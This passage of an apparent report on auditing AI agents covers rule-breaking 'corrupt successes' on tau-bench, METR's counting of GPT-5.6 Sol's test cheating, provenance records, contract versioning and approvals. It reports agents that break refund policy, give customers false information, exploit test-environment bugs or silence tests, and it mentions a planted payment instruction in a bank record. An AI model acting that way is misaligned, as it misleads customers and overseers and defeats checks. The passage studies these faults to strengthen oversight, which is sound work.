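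Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), down from 54.6% and 53.3% on version 1.1. The new version has stricter criteria and larger tasks, so the drop can't be attributed to the criteria alone. Cognition sells a coding agent, and the benchmark's scores come from a rubric, not from decisions to merge. A low score can also result from an ordinary bug. Still, the best current models fall well short of what these maintainers want.

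### The right result by a forbidden route

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use the term "corrupt success" for cases where an agent reaches the correct final state but breaks the rules along the way. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark that Advani used. Each model tried each task four times.

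GPT-5 then read the transcripts as a judge and scored each run on six conditions. Four concerned integrity: whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy accurately, did what it claimed to have done, and reported data correctly. The other two were whether it respected the customer's stated wishes and answered her questions. Let *U* be 1 if the benchmark passed the run and 0 otherwise, and let each *I* be 1 if the run met that condition and 0 otherwise. Like the score that Banerjee and colleagues use, the stricter score is a product, so one violation makes it 0:

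*U*′ = *U* × *I*₁ × *I*₂ × … × *I*₆

The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Tasks and model | Benchmark success rate | Rate under the stricter score | Successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
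| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The stricter score also changes the ranking. A retailer choosing between Kimi and Mistral by the benchmark's success rate would pick Mistral, which broke the rules in three-quarters of its successes.

The range of 27 to 78% covers more than successes that came by a forbidden route. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt airline runs by hand and counted 50 that involved a breach of policy in what the agent did or decided. In most of the others, the agent had told the customer something false about the policy or the data. That is closer to an omission in the contract, because the benchmark often had no check on what the agent said.

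In one run, an agent passed the check despite breaking policy and giving the customer false information. The customer had changed a flight and asked for the refund to go onto a travel certificate. When the booking system rejected the certificate, the agent switched the refund to her gift card without the explicit consent that the policy required. The run passed because the benchmark's expected final state happened to have the refund on the gift card. The agent had also told the customer that her second flight left at 5 pm, when it left at 11 pm.

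In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, then passed her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. The colleague could easily have paid her compensation she was not entitled to.

Manual review confirmed 124 of the 131 cases, but it covered only runs that the judge had flagged, so it does not measure how many violations the judge missed. The score also weights every violation equally, so an agent that misstates a baggage rule does as badly as one that makes an unauthorised payment. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk, which a shop would need to do before acting on such figures.

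Corrupt successes differ from the false successes in Advani's study, though the two are easy to confuse. Advani points out that no run can be both, because a false success has failed the benchmark's check and a corrupt success has passed it. Auditing only failed runs will therefore miss every corrupt success.

### When the agent aims at the check

Agents can also pass a check by exploiting it, and the institution must then decide how to count the attempt. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR considers a model to be cheating if it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software.

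| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The model and its attempts are the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks.

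An institution paying for work should count these attempts as failures, because the agent did not do the work within the limits. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the same choice in an earlier version of Cognition's benchmark, which gives zero to any run flagged for unfair internet use. A researcher who wants to measure the model's capability has a harder problem, because an attempt in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have succeeded honestly.

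The verdict record should therefore list any finding of cheating separately from the check's result, so that a later reader can apply a different rule to the same attempts. The contract should also name the disallowed strategies in advance. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so clear wording may prevent some cheating.

### What happens after acceptance

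A maintainer's approval is a better check than a program's, but approved work can still fail to do its job. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that agents wrote to make software run faster and that maintainers merged. On the main workload, 18 met the study's standard for delivering an improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Because the sample is small, the true share of changes in that second group could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

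The tests that came with these changes did little to help the maintainers. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests also passed on the old code, so passing them did not show that the change had fixed anything. Nearly half of the merged changes altered the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover.

A merge may also add to later maintenance. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) studied refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does. Maintainers merged 73.5% of the agents' changes, many of which introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks for errors and poor style. Often the same change removed other warnings, so the net effect on a project is unclear. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined maintenance after merging and, on several measures, found larger differences among agents than between agents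 and people. Institutions should therefore track later problems separately for each agent.

Good work can also go unused because reviewers are reluctant to accept it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For every type of change, more reviewers rated the AI-written version lower than rated it higher. The gap was smallest for added tests (81 reviewers to 39) and largest for refactoring (146 to 21). Reviewers' experience made no detectable difference. These are survey answers, and the merge rate for refactoring suggests that reluctant reviewers still accept many such changes in practice.

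*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that maintainers had labelled as "slop", or worthless AI output. The maintainers had closed most of them without comment or review, and sometimes the only reason they gave was that the change looked AI-generated. Some of these changes may have been good, but others could not be built or contained an incorrect fix, so the study can't establish how much valid work the maintainers rejected. Maintainers can still reasonably want more than a passed test, since the tests on the merged speed improvements proved so little.

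### How far better contracts would help

One reply is that the contracts were simply poor. If the institution writes down the missing requirements and builds verifiers for them, the gap between passing the check and completing the task should shrink.

For omissions, the reply is largely right. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, had three raters at Google judge 52 bug fixes that had all passed their tests. Each rater first wrote their own list of requirements for each bug. Their agreement was only 0.31 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. They disagreed, for example, about what had caused the bug and whether unnecessary changes were acceptable. The raters then worked through these disagreements and wrote a shared list for each bug. Three new raters using these lists reached 0.66.

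Everyone can agree on a list that leaves something out, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. Good lists also take work. When a language model drafted lists for 50 bugs, people had to correct 44 of them. Lu and colleagues report that each FrontierCode task took a maintainer more than 40 hours. A shop can justify that much work for a refund template it will use thousands of times, but hardly for a one-off job.

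Some checks can be improved with much less effort. FrontierCode runs an agent's new tests on the old code and requires them to fail. This rule would have caught the useless tests in 17 of the merged speed improvements.

Better contracts also help with forbidden routes, provided the institution has written down its rules and kept a trace. A verifier can then check for the manager's approval as well as the £80. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the unwritten rules that experienced staff follow without thinking.

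Strengthening the checks only partly addresses agents that aim to pass them rather than complete the task. FrontierCode's task authors try to pass their own criteria with deliberately wrong solutions, then fix any criteria that accept them. This removes the weaknesses they can find, but a capable agent may find others, and each new criterion gives it another target.

A better check on Friday cannot detect that the bank will return the refund on Tuesday. The shop could require the refund to stand for 30 days before the verifier passes it, but every case would then stay open for a month, and the bank might still return the money on day 31.

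The reply also doesn't deal with work that nobody uses. The shop could write into the contract that a manager must act on the agent's report, but the agent would then fail if the manager chose not to, which it doesn't control. Before commissioning the report, someone should have asked whether the shop needed it.

### Delayed outcome records

An institution can learn about these remaining cases only by looking again later. A delayed outcome record is an entry made after the verdict that describes what happened to the work.

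| Record | What it may reveal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A returned or reversed payment | The customer did not keep the money | She disputed the charge with her bank as well, and the shop cancelled one of two refunds |
| A second complaint about the same order | The refund solved only part of her problem | The second problem is new |
| A merged change that maintainers later undo or repair | The change did not work or caused other faults | The project changed direction |
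| A report that nobody has opened | The work served no purpose | People read a copy that was sent by email |

Each entry needs the contract and attempt identifiers so that an auditor can trace the complaint to the work. Like the entry for a late refund, it is recorded alongside the verdict and doesn't replace it.

When a refund goes wrong, the shop should first rerun the original check on the saved evidence. If the check now fails, the earlier verdict was a false pass and the verifier needs repair. If it passes again, the fault lies in the contract, the steps the agent took, or something that happened later. Without this rerun, the shop may spend months improving a verifier that was already working.

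Complaints alone will understate the problem, because many people never complain. To correct for this, the shop can contact a random sample of the silent customers. Let *N* be the number of tasks that passed, *d* the number with a bad outcome on record within 90 days, and *q* the share of the remaining tasks that turn out to be incomplete when somebody asks. The share of passed tasks that were not really complete is then:

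gap = *d*/*N* + (1 − *d*/*N*) × *q*

Suppose 1,000 refunds pass, and 30 of them bounce or lead to another complaint. The shop phones 100 of the other 970 customers and finds that four are still owed money. The estimated gap is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.04, or about 6.9%, more than twice the 3% known from bounced refunds and complaints. A sample of 100 is small, so the true figure could be roughly 4 to 13%, but even that range is more useful than a count of complaints.

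The shop should compare this figure with the same figure for refunds handled by its staff, since some refunds bounce no matter who sends them. METR needed its 47 human-written changes for the same reason. Both groups also need the same 90 days, or a new agent will look better than the staff just because its customers have had less time to complain.

People outside the agent's control should collect these records. If the shop starts rewarding its agent for receiving few complaints, the agent can earn the reward by making it harder to complain.

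## Output lineage: tracing a result to its sources

Suppose the customer complains that the confirmation message promised her £75, although the payment service shows a refund of £80.00. To find out where the £75 came from, an auditor has to trace the message back to the sources the agent used to write it. The attempt record lists the agent's steps in order, but the auditor needs to know how those steps are linked.

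### The PROV model

PROV, the W3C's vocabulary for such links, has three main classes. An entity is a thing, such as a policy, a charge record or a message. An activity is something that happens, such as a call to the payment service. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity. Here, the refunds manager, the shop and the AI system are all agents.

Four relations carry most of the information. An activity *used* an entity, and an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity. An entity *wasDerivedFrom* an earlier one if its content came from there. One agent *actedOnBehalfOf* another if it worked under the other's authority. When nothing goes wrong, the refund looks like this:

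| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Refund call | used | Refund policy, version 3 |
| Refund call | used | Charge record 5127-B, £80.00 |
| Refund of £80.00 | wasGeneratedBy | Refund call |
| Refund of £80.00 | wasDerivedFrom | Charge record 5127-B |
| Confirmation message | wasGeneratedBy | Email call |
| Confirmation message | wasDerivedFrom | Refund of £80.00 |
| Refund agent | actedOnBehalfOf | Payments team |

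The auditor starts at the message and follows the links back. If the message derives from the refund, which has the right amount, the agent miscopied the figure. If it derives from an old template with £75 already filled in, the error came from the template. The shop can then follow the links forwards from the template to every other message made from it. It can find work that relied on a policy it has since replaced in the same way.

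### Adding the model's part

One link in that table omits a step. The refund policy went to a language model, not to the payment service, and the model's response led to the payment call. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover this step. Each model call becomes its own activity, which uses a prompt and a particular model with particular settings, and generates a response. Another PROV relation, *wasInformedBy*, links the tool call to the model call behind it. Once a developer has marked each tool and wrapped the model calls, the software records all this as the agent runs.

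The extension puts model calls in the same graph as ordinary computing tasks because errors pass between them. The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For every printed layer, sensors record the state of the part, a physics simulation tests possible settings for the next layer, and a scoring program rates them. An agent running on GPT-4o then picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one bad early choice may spoil much of the part. If the choice for layer 2 looks odd, an engineer can retrieve the exact prompt and response, trace them back to the sensor readings, and list the later layers that the decision fed into.

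The evaluation was preliminary. It demonstrated these searches on a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the live link between sensors and simulation was unfinished. It did not measure how many errors the graph helped people find.

The forward search also can't show how a decision influenced later work, although Souza and colleagues present it as doing so. It follows *used* and *wasGeneratedBy* links, which establish that a later step received the decision but not that the decision changed anything.

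### Influence and support

Wang and colleagues define nine relations to capture such differences. PROV has three of them and weaker forms of four others, but lacks the remaining two.

| Relation | Example from the refund | Counterpart in PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The software gave the charge record to the refund call | Same |
| Generate | The refund call produced the refund | Same |
| Derive | The amount in the message came from the refund | Same |
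| Depend-on | With a different charge record, the agent would have requested a different amount | Weaker: the step received the record |
| Trigger | Without the complaint, the agent would not have made the call at all | Weaker: one step informed another |
| Update | In the order's status field, "refunded" replaced "charged twice" | Weaker: one item is a revision of another |
| Invalidate | After a bank notice that the second charge never went through, the agent may no longer rely on its finding that the shop owes £80 | Weaker: an item ceased to exist |
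| Support | The two charge records justify the claim that the customer paid twice | None |
| Contradict | The bank notice and the second charge record cannot both be right | None |

These relations can record that a source influenced a step without supporting it. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to refund a customer who may have paid twice. It searches old support tickets and finds that a colleague refunded a different customer in full last month, so it issues the refund. Without that ticket, it would have asked a manager. The ticket changed what the agent did, but another customer's refund is not evidence that this customer paid twice. The agent's step should therefore have a Use link and a Depend-on link to the ticket, but no Support link.

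A source can support a result without having influenced it. Policy version 3 justifies the refund even if the agent never opened the policy, so a correct refund doesn't show that the agent read it. An agent can also draw on a source that doesn't support its result. If the policy promises to *start* refunds within a day and the agent tells the customer that her money will *arrive* within a day, the agent's statement is derived from the policy but not supported by it.

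Influence and support need different tests. Rerunning the step without the ticket tests influence, but one rerun may not be enough because a model's output varies between runs. To test support, a reader looks at only the source and the claim and judges whether the source, if true, justifies the claim. The shop has to set the standard for that judgement in advance, or two readers will apply different ones.

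Wang and colleagues give a procedure for building a reduced graph for auditors who only need to check what supports a claim. The procedure keeps only the links for support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation. It adds a "candidate" link where content could have travelled from a source to a claim but nobody has judged how the two are related. In their worked example, a candidate link shows that a memory item that was later discredited may have reached the final answer. The reduced graph no longer shows what caused each step, and two runs that reached the same claims by different routes can look identical in it, so a list of sources is a poor substitute for the full record.

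### The right action on the wrong authority

Support, as defined here, depends only on content. An unapproved draft with the same wording as policy version 3 would support the refund equally well. Wang and colleagues define no relation for authorisation, but mention one as a possible addition.

Salas tested whether agents cite records that have authority over the case. In Study 1, the language model Phi-4 had to choose an action and cite the records that governed it. Salas wrote the five scenarios and the 13 records, which included drafts, expired waivers and research notes as distractions. Salas ran each scenario with three random seeds, for 15 runs in all.

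In the ordinary version, a search supplied up to four matching records, and the model had instructions to reject the distracting kinds. Two governed versions added a separate step in which the model judged which records applied, before the system accepted them as grounds for the action. One ran this step only when the model flagged a case as needing it, and the other ran it every time.

| Version | Runs with the expected action | Runs citing a record that did not govern the case | Model calls |
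|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 15 of 15 | 6 | 30 |
| Governed, when flagged | 15 of 15 | 0 | 36 |
| Governed, every time | 15 of 15 | 2 | 41 |

A test of outcomes alone would score all three versions as perfect. The six faulty runs come from only two scenarios, a harmless change to an internal theme and an unresolved proposal to use biometric data. Both failed with every seed. Neither had a governing record (*G* was empty, in the earlier notation), so the model should have cited nothing. It cited something anyway, including a research note for the biometric case. In the nine runs where a governing policy existed, ordinary retrieval produced no such errors.

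This suggests a simple precaution, which Salas did not test: letting the agent state that no record applies and having someone review those cases. The governed versions did better, but they also used more model calls, so the study can't separate the effect of better record-keeping from that of an additional check. The version that checked every time accepted an irrelevant exception in two runs. The other version never ran its check on the theme change, which may be why it avoided such errors. Salas concedes that ordinary retrieval with an independent check on which records apply might do as well as the governed versions.

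### When one agent hires another

Suppose a shop's refund agent, A, asks an outside agent, B, whether a customer paid twice. B hires another agent, C, to fetch the bank's records, but C fetches the records for the wrong card. A sees only B's answer, "confirmed".

Suppose A hires B for a task, and B hires C to do part of it. A has no contract with C, so it can neither check C directly nor hold it liable, and B may not want to reveal its supplier. Tomašev and colleagues therefore make B responsible for checking C's work. B obtains proof from C and passes A the full chain of signed statements with its own result. A then checks B's own work and uses the signed statements to confirm that B verified C's part. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims compensation from B, which then claims it from C.

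Much depends on what the signed statements contain. In one example from the proposal, B sends a progress report that lists C's sub-task as completed, with a quality score of 0.87 and five hours of processor time. That report would be useless here, since C may have done careful work on the wrong card. A also still has to trust B's ability to check the work, which a third party would certify under the proposal.

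To check C's part for itself, A would need at least:

- the contract that B gave C, including the card number
- C's signed output, with links to the bank records it used
- B's verdict on that output and the evidence B read
- a link from C's output to the part of B's answer that rests on it

A could then compare the card in the contract with the card in the records. If the bank records are confidential, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a computation ran correctly without revealing the data. The proof would catch this mistake only if the card number were part of what C had to prove.

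A complete chain of responsibility doesn't show where the content came from. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026) therefore keep two graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where information came from and where it can flow. Suppose the bank record contains a planted instruction to send £500 to another account. A, B and C all hold valid authority, so the first graph looks normal. Only the second shows that the instruction came from a document that isn't an authorized source of instructions. Surapani and colleagues want the system to check both graphs before every tool call.

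### Where the links break

Long tasks often exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so software replaces the early part with a summary. Salas tested how this affects lineage, using a history of about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a limit of about 6,000. The history contained two corrections. The same model received either a model-written summary or linked records retrieved from the log, and had to recover everything connected with the second correction.

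The model succeeded in all 40 runs of each of three set-ups when it had the linked records, but in only one, seven and none when it had summaries. Rewriting the records as ordinary prose made no difference, so the records helped because they were complete. Salas had selected the three set-ups in advance, and in a later test a summary preserved the facts the model needed, so summaries don't always lose lineage. A shop should still keep the original text and link each summary to it.

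If several agents write to a shared memory and each new entry overwrites the last, an agent may act on a note whose author and source are no longer recorded. Deleting a false note makes this worse, because the auditor can no longer see what the agents relied on. It is better to record a version, writer and source for every entry, and to mark false entries as invalid instead of deleting them.

Copied text carries no record of where it came from. If an agent issuing refunds for a shop enters "80.00", and that figure appears in both the charge record and the customer's email, comparing the text won't show which one the agent used. The shop can avoid this problem by having the refund tool accept only a charge number and look up the amount itself, so that the software records which charge the amount came from.

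People also change things outside the system. A manager may have put the £75 in the confirmation message by editing the agent's draft in an email program. If the software keeps only the final message, the auditor will probably blame the agent. The edit needs its own entry with the manager's name and both versions of the text. Souza and colleagues point to PROV-DfA, an earlier extension of PROV that records what people do while steering a workflow.

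### How much to record

Reviewing lineage records usually costs more than storing them. If a shop issues 10,000 refunds a day and a person needs two minutes to judge whether the cited records support each one, the review takes about 333 hours a day.

Wang and colleagues argue against logging in the finest detail the budget allows, because even a word-by-word log doesn't show what a step depended on or what supported it. They would log each step, then spend the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun steps and on people who use a fixed standard to judge whether steps are supported. For high-impact tool calls, they accept that an organization may also need to record the source of every argument, such as the amount and the account number.

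Tomašev and colleagues likewise propose light monitoring for routine tasks and intensive monitoring for critical ones, with stricter treatment of actions that nobody can undo. They worry that poorer users will end up with the less reliable service, and that agents competing on price will skip checks. They therefore want compulsory checks for some classes of work, including financial transactions, which would cover even an £80 refund. A shop might divide its records like this:

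| Type of step | What the shop keeps | What an auditor cannot do later |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, deletions and messages to customers | Full inputs and outputs, the source of each argument, and whatever a rerun needs | Tell what influenced the model without rerunning it |
| Reading and drafting | Identifiers and versions of what the step read and produced | Rerun the step, or see what it read if the source has gone |
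| Routine internal work | The result and the verdict | Find where the result came from, or which other work shares its error |

A step's risk depends on what later uses it. If an agent misreads a policy and saves its summary to memory, a thousand refunds may be based on the mistake, even though reading a policy looks harmless. When a payment is fully recorded, an auditor can still trace it back only to the first step that lacks links to its sources. Identifiers and versions take up little space, so it makes sense to record them for every step, including routine ones.

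The shop can also keep the full record for a random sample of tasks. If it samples 1% of 10,000 routine tasks a day, a fault that affects one task in 500 has about an 86% chance of appearing in the sample within ten days (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). Sampling is a good way to discover such faults, but it rarely helps a customer who disputes a particular result, because there is a 99% chance that the shop didn't keep the full record of that task.

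## Changing a contract after work has begun

When refund policy version 4 replaces version 3, the shop can use lineage to find every refund that relied on the old version. It must then decide which version applies to each one.

Contracts change because an institution adopts a new policy, someone finds an error in the contract, or the need behind the task changes. For example, a customer might cancel the card that the refund was going to.

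The contract should stay as it is when a user complains that the work fails to meet an existing requirement. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* separates such complaints from messages that add or clarify a requirement. In its example, a user of a drawing program adds a requirement by asking for connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape. If the user later reports that a line stayed where it was, the agent still has work to do on that requirement.

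Changing a contract creates a danger that earlier work will be judged by the new rules. If the rule requiring a manager's approval for refunds began on Friday, the agent did not break it by making a refund without approval on Thursday. If the shop changes Thursday's pass to a fail, its records will show a breach that never happened.

The opposite danger is that somebody loosens the rule so that failed work passes. For example, after the agent has refunded £75 instead of £80, a manager could edit the contract to accept any refund within 10% of the charge.

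Some edits that turn a fail into a pass are legitimate, such as accepting "settled" from the card network that uses that word instead of "completed". A useful test is whether the owner would have approved the edit before seeing the result and would apply it to every refund on that network. Song has a similar rule that requirements change through an authorised process, never because an implementation was failing them. A team may retire an obsolete test case after a review, but may not drop a failing one just so that a release can pass.

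### A change procedure

A shop could handle every change in six steps:

1. **Request.** Somebody files a written request that names the current version, the new wording and the work it would affect.
2. **Owner.** The contract's named owner accepts or rejects it. If the owner's own results depend on the change, someone else decides.
3. **Reason.** The owner records the reason, the evidence for it and the authority for the decision.
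4. **New version.** An accepted change gets a new version number, and the old text stays in the record.
5. **Effective time.** The owner sets a date and time, no earlier than the decision.
6. **Existing work.** The owner states which version applies to finished, running and waiting work.

*Position* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for software projects that people and AI agents share. Each proposal and the decision on it are stored as separate records, and rejected proposals stay on file. An auditor can then see, for example, that somebody asked three times to loosen a rule before an owner agreed.

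Each proposal also includes the number of the version it started from. Without that number, if two managers edited version 3 at the same time, the second could undo the first one's change without noticing. Under the proposed procedure, the second manager has to compare the two changes or rewrite the proposal against the newer version.

If a change turns out badly, the owner can restore the earlier version. The evidence collected in the meantime stays in the record, but someone must recheck whether it applies to the restored version. Ten people tried the researchers' review software on their own projects and said it helped them understand agents' changes faster. The study didn't test whether the procedure keeps bad changes out.

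### The refund under policy version 4

Suppose policy version 4 requires a manager's approval for any refund above £50, and the shop brings it in at 16:00 on Friday. The refund contract moves from version 1 to version 2, which adds the approval as a condition. The owner might treat existing work like this, with made-up orders:

| Work at 16:00 | Example | Contract version | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|---|
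| Finished | £80 for order 5127, refunded at 15:03 | 1 | Checks it at 17:00 under version 1 |
| Running, payment not yet requested | £80 for order 5140 | 2 | Stops the agent before the payment call and asks a manager |
| Running, payment requested | £80 for order 5144, requested at 15:59 and still pending | 1 | Lets it finish |
| Waiting | £60 for order 5163 | 2 | Starts it under version 2 |

For orders like 5144, the shop could instead cancel the pending payment and ask for approval, if the payment service allows that. Either rule works if the owner sets it before looking at individual cases.

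The owner should also reconsider the deadlines. If the managers are busy, order 5140 may miss its 17:00 deadline because of a delay the agent didn't cause. An agent might also try to avoid the approval by sending two refunds of £40, but the contract already requires exactly one refund.

The verifier checks order 5127 an hour after the new policy begins, but it still uses version 1. The new policy requires approval before payment, and at 15:03 nobody required one. Some new rules can reasonably apply to old work. If a new policy requires a written receipt for every customer, the shop can send receipts for last month's refunds. It should open a new task for each receipt and leave the old verdicts unchanged.

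The shop may still want to know whether old refunds would have passed under the new rule. It can run a second check on them and store the result beside the first.

| | Original verdict | Second verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 5127-R2 | 5127-R2 |
| Contract | Version 1, under policy version 3 | Version 2, under policy version 4 |
| Verifier | "refund-check" 1.4 | "refund-check" 1.5, which also reads approvals |
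| Time | Friday 17:00:03 | Monday 10:15:20 |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail: no manager's approval |
| What it answers | Did the agent do what the shop asked? | Would the new rule have stopped this refund? |

The second verdict isn't evidence of misconduct, so it shouldn't count towards the agent's error rate. It is useful for planning, because if the shop runs the same check on all of last month's refunds, it learns how many approvals its managers will have to handle. Anyone who thinks the shop applied the wrong version can appeal.

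### Approvals that lapse when something changes

An approval can go out of date too. If a manager approves the £80 refund for order 5140 at 16:20 and the agent then changes the amount to £95, the manager has not agreed to the £95 payment.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes tying each approval to the versions of the context, rule, software component, input and output that the reviewer saw. If any of these changes before the agent acts, the approval lapses. The system also rechecks the current policy just before the action. An approval does not lapse merely because the reviewer leaves, as when a manager approves a refund and then goes home.

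Zabolotnii tested this with 18 short scenarios, each ending in a proposed action. The full model, which tracks versions, gave the expected answer in all 18. A stateless check, which uses only the current value of each condition, was right in 12. A version that reused old checks and approvals after the policy or context had changed was right in 13, and one that treated a reviewer as always available was right in 16.

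Zabolotnii wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, so the perfect score shows that the program follows its own specification, not how often it would be right in a real shop. The errors of the simpler versions of the program are more informative because they show what goes wrong when a system doesn't keep track of which version of the contract somebody approved.

A later test suggests that other designs can do this equally well. It used 72 attempted actions from 24 artificial episodes in which an agent tried to merge code. Two sessions of GPT-6 Sol labelled every attempt by reading the policy. Zabolotnii's program and a separately written program that also kept versions and approvals both matched all 72 labels.

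### How much work to repeat

After a contract changes, the safe course is to repeat all the work that the new version might affect. In Study 3, Salas tested whether lineage can reduce that work, using a supplier-approval process whose six tasks were all complete. Before the process closed, a new version of the privacy rules changed the evidence required for one task, the data-processing agreement. Both methods received the amendment.

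| Over three random seeds | With lineage | Without lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a current state | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Tasks repeated | 3 | 18 |
| Completion records kept, per run | 5 | 0 |

In each run, the system used the dependencies recorded in the lineage to repeat only the affected task. The comparison method repeated all six tasks because it had no lineage to show which ones the amendment affected.

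The saving was sixfold because Salas built a case in which one task out of six depended on the changed rule. If five had depended on it, the saving would have been small. Salas also gave the system the change and the dependencies, so it didn't have to notice that the rules had changed or work out which tasks relied on them. The three seeds repeated a single case, and Salas didn't measure the time or money spent.

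Selective repetition is safe only if the supplied dependencies are complete. If nobody recorded that a task relied on the privacy rules, the system will leave that task out of date when those rules change, whereas a full rerun would update it. Salas accepts a full rerun as the safe alternative when lineage is missing. For refunds, though, the shop should repeat only the check, since repeating the task would pay the customer twice.

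When an agent has to revise its work, the verifier should recheck the old conditions along with the new one. The October 2026 benchmark of evolving requirements tested 12 models on 61 programming tasks whose requirements grew in stages. When a stage added information that the agent couldn't have had earlier, the agent implemented the new behaviour in its first response in 77.3% of cases. But 11.4% of requirements that had already been met failed a later check.

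Corrections didn't reliably solve this. Agents could make up to two corrective revisions at each stage, but only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct. Even when an agent repaired the reported requirement, 20.9% of those repairs left another stated requirement unmet. A verifier that tested only the latest request would have missed these faults.

On average, models completed 40.3% of tasks when they received every requirement at the start, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when they also received corrections. The results therefore don't mean that an institution should avoid changing its requirements. Staged requests gave the agents more turns to work on the task, which may explain some of the gain. The benchmark only adds requirements, so it doesn't show how well agents cope when somebody withdraws one.

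### Contract versions and verifier versions

A new verdict can differ from the old one because the contract changed or because the verifier did. The record should show which one changed. If the contract changed, both verdicts may be right, since the verifier judged the work against different terms each time. If the shop repaired a faulty verifier and the terms stayed the same, at least one verdict is wrong. The shop should then act on the corrected verdict and keep the old one as a record of the error.

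The right fix for the "settled" refunds depends on the contract's wording. If the contract requires the word "completed", it needs a new version. If it requires only that the payment has gone through, and a programmer chose to make the verifier check for "completed", the verifier needs to be fixed and the contract stays the same.

Under Song's versioning rule for agent contracts, the contract's version goes up only when the required behaviour changes. New test scenarios or a new implementation don't affect it, and each release lists its evaluators' versions separately. When a policy changes, the owner updates the contract before anyone updates the tests.

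Each rule inside the contract also has a permanent identifier. If the shop retires rule R04, no later rule may use that number, so an old verdict that cites R04 still refers to the same rule. Song offers this as good practice but hasn't measured its effect.

A repaired verifier can look better than it is if people test it on the cases that exposed its faults. Zabolotnii tested a program that checks file changes proposed by a coding agent. Of 24 changes that needed human review, such as edits that silence a test, the program let seven through before a repair and none after it. Zabolotnii reports both results and notes that the second comes from the same cases that prompted the repair.

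A model from another company then wrote 124 new cases without seeing the program. The program let through 35 of the 79 changes that, according to the model's labels, it should have stopped. Zabolotnii reviewed all 35 and set aside those caused by the test set-up or outside the program's intended scope. That left 16 misses out of 62, or 26%.

### Two published corrections

Organisations that measure AI models face the same problem on a larger scale, because other people have already quoted the old figures. METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, both corrected prominent measurements in 2026.

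METR's error was in the analysis. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. Let *t* be the time a person needs for a task, *h* the model's 50% horizon, and *β* the steepness of the curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The program should have chosen the *h* and *β* that best fitted the results. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, it also applied a penalty that grew with *β*², which made every curve too flat. Suppose a curve passes through an 80% success rate at two hours. With *β* = 2, the 50% horizon is four hours, but with *β* = 1, it is eight. (These values are made up, and the real effect was much smaller.)

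METR corrected the error on 3 March. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It had less effect on the 50% horizons of earlier models, but more on their 80% horizons. The tasks and the models' attempts stayed the same, so METR only had to redo the calculation.

The same note includes many other reasonable analyses of the data. For example, leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR published these results as alternatives and did not adopt any of the methods behind them. This is sensible, because an organisation that switches whenever it finds another reasonable method could end up choosing the results it prefers.

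Epoch's errors were in the test itself, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems divided into Tiers 1–3 and the hardest, Tier 4. On 11 May, Epoch posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised new scores after human review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the 12 June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

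| | METR, March 2026 | Epoch AI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
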